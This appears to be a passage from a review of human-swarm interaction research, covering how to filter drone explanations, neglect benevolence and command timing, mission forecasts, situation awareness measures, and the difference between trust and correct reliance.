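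Reading time also reduces fan-out. If the operator in the earlier example spends five seconds reading an explanation each time a drone needs attention, fan-out falls from ten drones to seven. But if the explanation saves ten seconds of looking for the cause, supervision becomes faster overall. Studies that measure only reading time or only understanding cannot show whether an explanation saves time.

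### What each remedy can hide

Every way of reducing detail removes something that an operator might need.

| Remedy | What the operator sees | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | Explanations above a set priority | A common cause behind many minor reports |
| Adaptive filter | Fewer or shorter explanations when many are waiting | Reasons during the busiest moments |
| Detail only for uncertain decisions | Full explanations when the software's confidence is low | Confident mistakes |
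| Detail on request | A summary, with reasons available | Problems that nobody thinks to ask about |
| Heatmap or group totals | The state of the whole swarm | A single faulty drone |

A fixed filter evaluates each report separately. Suppose ten drones each report a slight loss of positioning accuracy. Each report has a low priority, so the filter removes all ten, although together they suggest that something is jamming the signal. A program that receives all the reports, like the assistant in Mualla and colleagues' system, could combine them into one explanation before filtering. The weakness of an adaptive filter is that it is likely to have the most explanations to remove when several things are going wrong. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend ranking explanations by uncertainty and by the consequences for the mission, and accept that operators will then miss some of the drones' actions.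 Ranked by consequence, a possible survivor would appear above a change in the weather.

Explaining only uncertain decisions works well if the software's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. Suppose the drones make 80 high-confidence detections, of which four are wrong, and 20 low-confidence detections, of which eight are wrong. Full explanations for the low-confidence group would cover two-thirds of the mistakes with only a fifth of the explanations. The other four mistakes would reach the operator with no sign that they needed checking. The false mist report that only two of seven experienced viewners noticed was this kind of mistake, because the drone had reported it with high confidence.

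Detail on request works only if the operator knows there is something to ask about. In the hurricane case, where casualties were missed, the display might need to mark streets where the drones' images were poor. Showing detail about one drone can also hide the others. An early version of FleetScape automatically zoomed in on the drone a pilot selected and then followed it. Pilots lost track of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues made the zoom gentler. Pilots also found it hard to select moving drones in crowded areas and had to use a separate list.

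The pilots suggested grouping drones by the building they were inspecting, which would give an operator a level of detail between the whole fleet and a single drone. A search display could show one line for each street and list the individual drones only when the operator selected that line. Each line could show the group's worst camera or oldest report as well as its average, since the average alone could hide a faulty drone.

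The display could help with confident mistakes by asking the analyst to check the images for one in ten high-confidence detections, chosen at random. In the example above, this would add eight checks and have only about a 35% chance of finding any of the four mistakes, so it would not make a single mission much safer. Over many missions, however, the designers could estimate from the results how often the software is wrong when its confidence is high, and set the threshold for showing a full explanation accordingly.

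## Helping operators predict the swarm and decide when to intervene

An operator who has understood an explanation still has to decide whether and when to act. Acting as soon as possible, a sensible rule for many machines, can do harm with a swarm because the robots may still be responding to the previous command. The operator therefore has to predict what the swarm will do if nobody interferes, and what a new command would change.

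### Why a swarm may need time to settle

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that leaving a swarm alone for a while after a command can improve the result. They contrast it with neglect tolerance, the length of time a person can ignore a robot before performance suffers. Estimates of fan-out are based on neglect tolerance, so they treat time without attention as harmful to performance, but a swarm may use that time to finish organising itself.

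Suppose 20 drones, spread over a width of 160 metres, are gathering at one point. The operator wants to send them between two buildings in a column no more than 20 metres wide. While they gather, the drones fly straight towards each other, and the group's width halves every 10 seconds. After a column order they fly mostly forward, so the width halves only every 30 seconds. They also need 30 seconds after the order to line up.

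| Time | Operator orders the column at once | Operator waits 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 160 m wide | 160 m wide |
| 20 seconds | 101 m wide | 40 m wide, operator orders the column |
| 50 seconds | 50 m wide | 20 m wide and lined up, ready to go |
| 90 seconds | 20 m wide, ready to go | |

Waiting 20 seconds gets the column ready 40 seconds sooner. Waiting too long also delays the column. If the operator waits 40 seconds, the column is ready after 70 seconds, because the drones still need 30 seconds to line up.

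Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change depends linearly on the current state. They also gave an algorithm that calculates the best time to issue a command. A computer could use such an algorithm to tell the operator when to act.

### Commands that arrive late

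Walker and colleagues tested how people steer a swarm when communication is slow. Twenty-one people guided 40 simulated robots around a square 100 metres across to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together.

When the operator ordered a new heading, each robot misjudged the direction by a random amount. Each robot then adjusted its heading every two seconds to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. Every new order introduced new errors, so a swarm that received orders too often might never settle on a common heading.

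Each person completed the task under three conditions. The first had no delay. In the second, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture took 10 seconds to come back, so the operator saw no response for 20 seconds. The third had the same delays, but a shadow ahead of each robot showed where the robot would be if it kept its heading and speed.

| Measure (average) | No delay | Delay | Delay with predicted positions |
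|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands per person | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity (higher means better linked) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delays made people give fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But people with delays and no predictions also found fewer targets, so the experiment shows that waiting can help a swarm stay connected without showing that it improves the overall mission. The delays also gave operators outdated information, and the harm from that may have hidden a benefit of waiting. Walker (2017) later wrote in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* that operators who gave frequent commands had performed worse, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

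The predicted positions seem to have recovered most of the lost performance, since people using them did not find a significantly different number of targets than people working without delay. However, the paper reports no direct test of the predictions against the delay alone. The shadows were also a very simple forecast, showing where the robots would be before the next command took effect but not what the command would do.

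### How well people predict a swarm unaided

In a later experiment, Walker measured how accurately people could predict a swarm's movement. Twenty-six people watched 256 simulated robots gather, spread out or flock for 30 seconds. During each trial, they drew the area they expected the robots to cover at the end. The score was the overlap between the drawn area and the real one, divided by the total area the two covered together.

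| Behaviour | All predictions | Predictions in the first 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out | 66% | 63% |
| Gathering | 43% | 34% |
| Flocking | 40% | 25% |

If the two areas are the same size, a score of 25% means that only 40% of each area overlaps the other. People were therefore poor at predicting where a flock would be 15 seconds or more ahead. The high score for spreading out may be partly due to the measure, since a slip of the finger matters less when the swarm covers a large area.

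People's predictions of the swarm were equally accurate (51%) whether the display showed every robot or replaced the robots with an ellipse and a centre point. Most people still preferred to see every robot.

People also struggle to choose the right moment for a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people controlling a swarm as it changes shape can learn to approximate the best time, and that showing them the quantities on which the robots are trying to agree can help. *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues) reports that people in such tasks almost always act too early. In the column example, ordering the change 10 seconds too early loses 20 seconds, while ordering it 10 seconds too late loses only 10.

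Li and colleagues tried giving people a computer's advice on which commands to use. Twenty-one people planned routes for ten simulated robots by choosing a series of behaviours, such as flocking east or gathering, and how long each should last. Eleven could also enter just the durations and let an algorithm choose the best behaviours to match, but they did this for only 25% of their plans. Those with the algorithm completed 74% of maps and those without it 77%, and the lengths of their routes did not differ significantly.

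One possible reason is that the algorithm sometimes seemed to ignore obvious obstacles. When the durations were too short for the robots to reach the goal, it chose the plan that ended closest to the goal, even with an obstacle in between, which looked like a mistake to the user. With a short explanation, such as "The goal is out of reach in this time, so this plan ends as close as possible", the user would have known to enter longer durations.

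### Forecasts during a delivery mission

Abioye and colleagues tested a more sophisticated forecast with 180 people recruited online. Each person managed simulated drones that had to deliver 40 parcels within six minutes on a budget of £2,000. Participants could only add or remove drones, keeping between three and ten in use. More drones delivered the parcels sooner, but each additional drone raised the running cost by more than the last.

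The forecast came from a formal model, a mathematical description of the mission that a computer can analyse. It worked as follows:

1. The model divides the map into a small number of regions and each drone's battery charge into five levels. It starts from the drones' current positions and charge.
2. It gives each change, such as a flight to the next region, a rate. In the simplest version, the probability that a change with rate r happens within t seconds is 1 − e^(−rt).
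3. Real flight times varied less than this formula implies, so the researchers split each change into four steps, each four times as fast. For a flight that takes 10 seconds on average, this lowers the chance of arriving within 5 seconds from 39% to 14%.
4. The computer simulates the rest of the mission many times and estimates the probability of delivering every parcel within various times.
5. The display shows the time at which this probability reaches 99%.
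6. The computer repeats the calculation with one drone more and one drone fewer, and the buttons show how each choice would change the time and cost.

The display labelled the result "estimated completion time", but it is a cautious estimate. If mission times were normally distributed with a mean of 300 seconds and a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the display would show about 347 seconds, close to the limit of 360. An operator who took this for the most likely finishing time might pay for a drone the mission did not need.

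The study consisted of three experiments with 60 people each, and each person did two missions. The first experiment compared the forecast with no forecast. The second compared no forecast with a fake one, which added a random 200 to 400 seconds to the current time. The third compared the real and fake forecasts. The table shows how many of the 60 people in each of the first two experiments succeeded.

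| Result | No forecast, first experiment | Real forecast | No forecast, second experiment | Fake forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered every parcel in time | 29 | 46 | 25 | 46 |
| In time, and within 10% of the budget | 19 | 35 | 19 | 25 |
| In time, and within the budget | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

With the real forecast, people took an average of 314 seconds instead of 329 and delivered 39.6 parcels instead of 38.8. The cost per parcel did not change. People also completed many more missions, but they completed just as many with the fake forecast. After 160 seconds, every fake forecast was at or beyond the six-minute limit, even if only one parcel remained. It therefore acted as a constant warning, and people responded by using more drones.

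The number of people who finished on time and close to budget is a better test of whether the forecast helped them choose well. The real forecast did better on this measure, with 35 people against 25. But the groups were made up of different people, and the gap is only about 1.9 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Abioye and colleagues conclude that the real forecast improved performance overall.

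The researchers found no significant effect of the real forecast on workload or usability. They also argue that workload was equivalent with and without it, but their reported confidence interval, −0.32 to −0.281, does not contain the difference between their averages (0.03), so it is safer to say that they detected no difference. The study gives no result for trust because the questionnaire failed a reliability check, meaning that people's answers were not consistent enough to combine into one score.

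The simulator centrally assigned each free drone to the nearest delivery, so the drones were not a swarm in the strict sense. The researchers also removed unexpected drone failures from the model to avoid stressing participants, so the results apply to missions that go roughly as the model assumes, which is when operators least need an explanation. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024) did not investigate whether the forecast made the system more explainable, as they note in *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, an earlier report on the first experiment.

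### Measuring what an operator knows

People can succeed by responding to an alarm they do not understand, so researchers also need to measure situation awareness directly. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 31 people who helped 20 simulated robots search for a target. On a tablet, people marked dangerous areas for the robots to avoid and swiped to push nearby robots in a chosen direction. The robots could find the target on their own, but they stopped working if they entered a dangerous area.

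The researchers measured awareness with two standard methods. In the first, they paused each five-minute task twice, hid the screen and asked 14 questions about the robots' positions, the hazards and what would happen next. They could check these answers against the simulation. In the second, people rated their own awareness after the task. Their score was their understanding of the situation, minus the demands on their attention, plus the attention they had available.

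Performance was the distance between the centre of the working robots and the target, so a negative correlation means that people with better awareness got the robots closer. The table shows the correlations for people's second attempts.

| Measure of awareness | Correlation with distance from the target |
|---|---|
| All questions during the task | −0.61 |
| Perception | −0.64 |
| Understanding | −0.32 |
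| Projection | −0.60 |
| People's own ratings | Not significant |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives −0.57 for perception.) Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that displays should especially support perception and projection. But with only 31 people, the weaker correlation for understanding could be due to chance. The researchers also focused on the second attempts partly because these produced more significant correlations, so the results may look stronger than they are.

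The facts that the researchers classed as understanding included the robots' speed and how many were near the target, but not why the robots were moving as they were, so the results do not show that reasons are unimportant to an operator. The correlations also do not show that awareness caused good performance, because robots close to the target may have been easier to keep track of.

As in Cody and colleagues' experiment, people's sense of their own understanding was unreliable. Their ratings did not predict performance, and it is unclear how the ratings relate to the checked answers, because the paper reports a correlation of −0.51 between them but describes it as positive.

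Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, used the same 186 tasks to evaluate the tablet interface itself. At least one robot ended within 12 metres of the target in 98% of tasks, and at least half of the working robots did so in 85%. (The abstract gives 67% instead of 85%, but 67% is the share of tasks in which the centre of the group was that close.) At least half of the robots survived in 94% of tasks. The researchers credit the interface for these results, but they didn't test a different interface or let the robots search without an operator, so the study can't show how much the interface contributed.

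### Trust, reliance and correct intervention

Researchers often ask whether an explanation or display increases trust. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what the operator does, such as accepting the swarm's report or letting the swarm continue. Neither guarantees good decisions, because an operator can trust and rely on a swarm that is wrong.

Suppose a swarm makes 100 reports, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 60 of the right reports and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, making 70 correct decisions. With persuasive explanations, the operator accepts 76 of the right reports but rejects only 2 of the wrong ones, making 78 correct decisions. Trust, reliance and the number of correct decisions have all risen, but the operator also accepts 18 wrong reports instead of 10. If accepting a wrong report can leave a survivor behind, the explanations may have done more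 harm than good.

In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) varied a swarm's reliability and transparency in an experiment with 32 people to separate the trust that came from each. Trust from either source was associated with greater reliance on the swarm and faster responses. But people whose trust came from reliability were less likely to reject the swarm's output when it was wrong, while people whose trust came from transparency were more likely to reject it. This may be because people see less need to check a swarm with a good record, whereas transparency gives them information they can check. These findings are correlations, so they don't prove that transparency makes people better at catching errors.

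Other experiments have found that more information can change trust without improving performance, or can change trust in the wrong direction. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023), 120 people used a swarm to identify casualties. Those who could request high-quality pictures trusted the system more, but the human-swarm team performed no better.

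Walker found that people reported lower trust when they had a more detailed display. Twenty-two people steered 32 simulated robots in search of targets. Half of them also saw the communication links between robots, and a graph of the swarm's size and the targets found over the past minute. People with the extra information reported a higher workload and gave lower trust ratings in questionnaires after the trials, though not when asked during them. They did not find significantly more targets.

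Many participants said the extra information was unnecessary or distracting, and Walker recommends placing such information on the swarm itself instead of beside it. The evidence is weaker than the reported statistics suggest, because the tests appear to have treated several trials by the same person as independent. Walker also concludes that the extra elements led to poorer performance, which contradicts the results. If anything, people with more information spotted slightly more targets, though they did not always stay long enough to confirm them.

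Lower trust can be the right response. In Walker's experiment, people trusted the swarm less when the robots' headings varied more, which was often a sign that the group was losing cohesion. A display that revealed this problem and lowered trust would be useful, as long as operators then acted on it. Researchers should therefore count how often people intervene when they should and hold back when they should, and use trust ratings to help explain the results.

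### Can a forecast replace an explanation?

A forecast can work well when an operator has only a few possible actions and the computer can predict the result of each. The people delivering parcels had to choose how many drones to use, and the buttons showed the predicted effect of adding or removing one. A description of battery levels and flight times would have taken longer to read without changing the choice. Similarly, an operator who reads that the column will be "ready in 90 seconds if you order it now, or in 50 if you wait 20 seconds" can decide when to order it without knowing why the times differ.

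Operators can also check forecasts. If the computer predicts that a search will end at 3:15 and it ends at 3:40, the operator knows the forecast was wrong. An explanation of why the swarm turned left is harder to test during a mission. Better forecasts may also help people understand the current situation, as they did in Chen and colleagues' experiment with the supply robot.

Explanations are most useful when the forecast's assumptions are wrong. Suppose the delivery base can load only one parcel every 10 seconds. Forty parcels then take at least 400 seconds, however many drones are flying. A model that ignores loading would wrongly predict that another drone would save time. The operator could keep adding drones and see the predicted finish time get later without learning why. An explanation such as "Six drones are waiting to load" would show the operator the problem, and the operator could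 then try a different action, such as opening a second loading point.

A forecast also covers only the choices its designers included. If a headwind delays the drones, the operator might change their altitude, but a display that compares only numbers of drones won't show that option. Knowing why the swarm behaves as it does also helps in new situations, including missions without a forecast. For example, an operator who knows that every heading command brings back the robots' errors can work out that several quick corrections will do harm.

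For most missions, it would make sense to show the forecast first and give the reasons when the forecast changes sharply, when events no longer match it or when the operator asks. The forecast's main assumption, such as "assuming no more drones fail", should stay visible. This is a design judgement, since none of these experiments compared a forecast alone, an explanation alone and both together. A useful comparison would include some missions in which the model was wrong, and measure whether operators noticed and chose an action that solved the problem.
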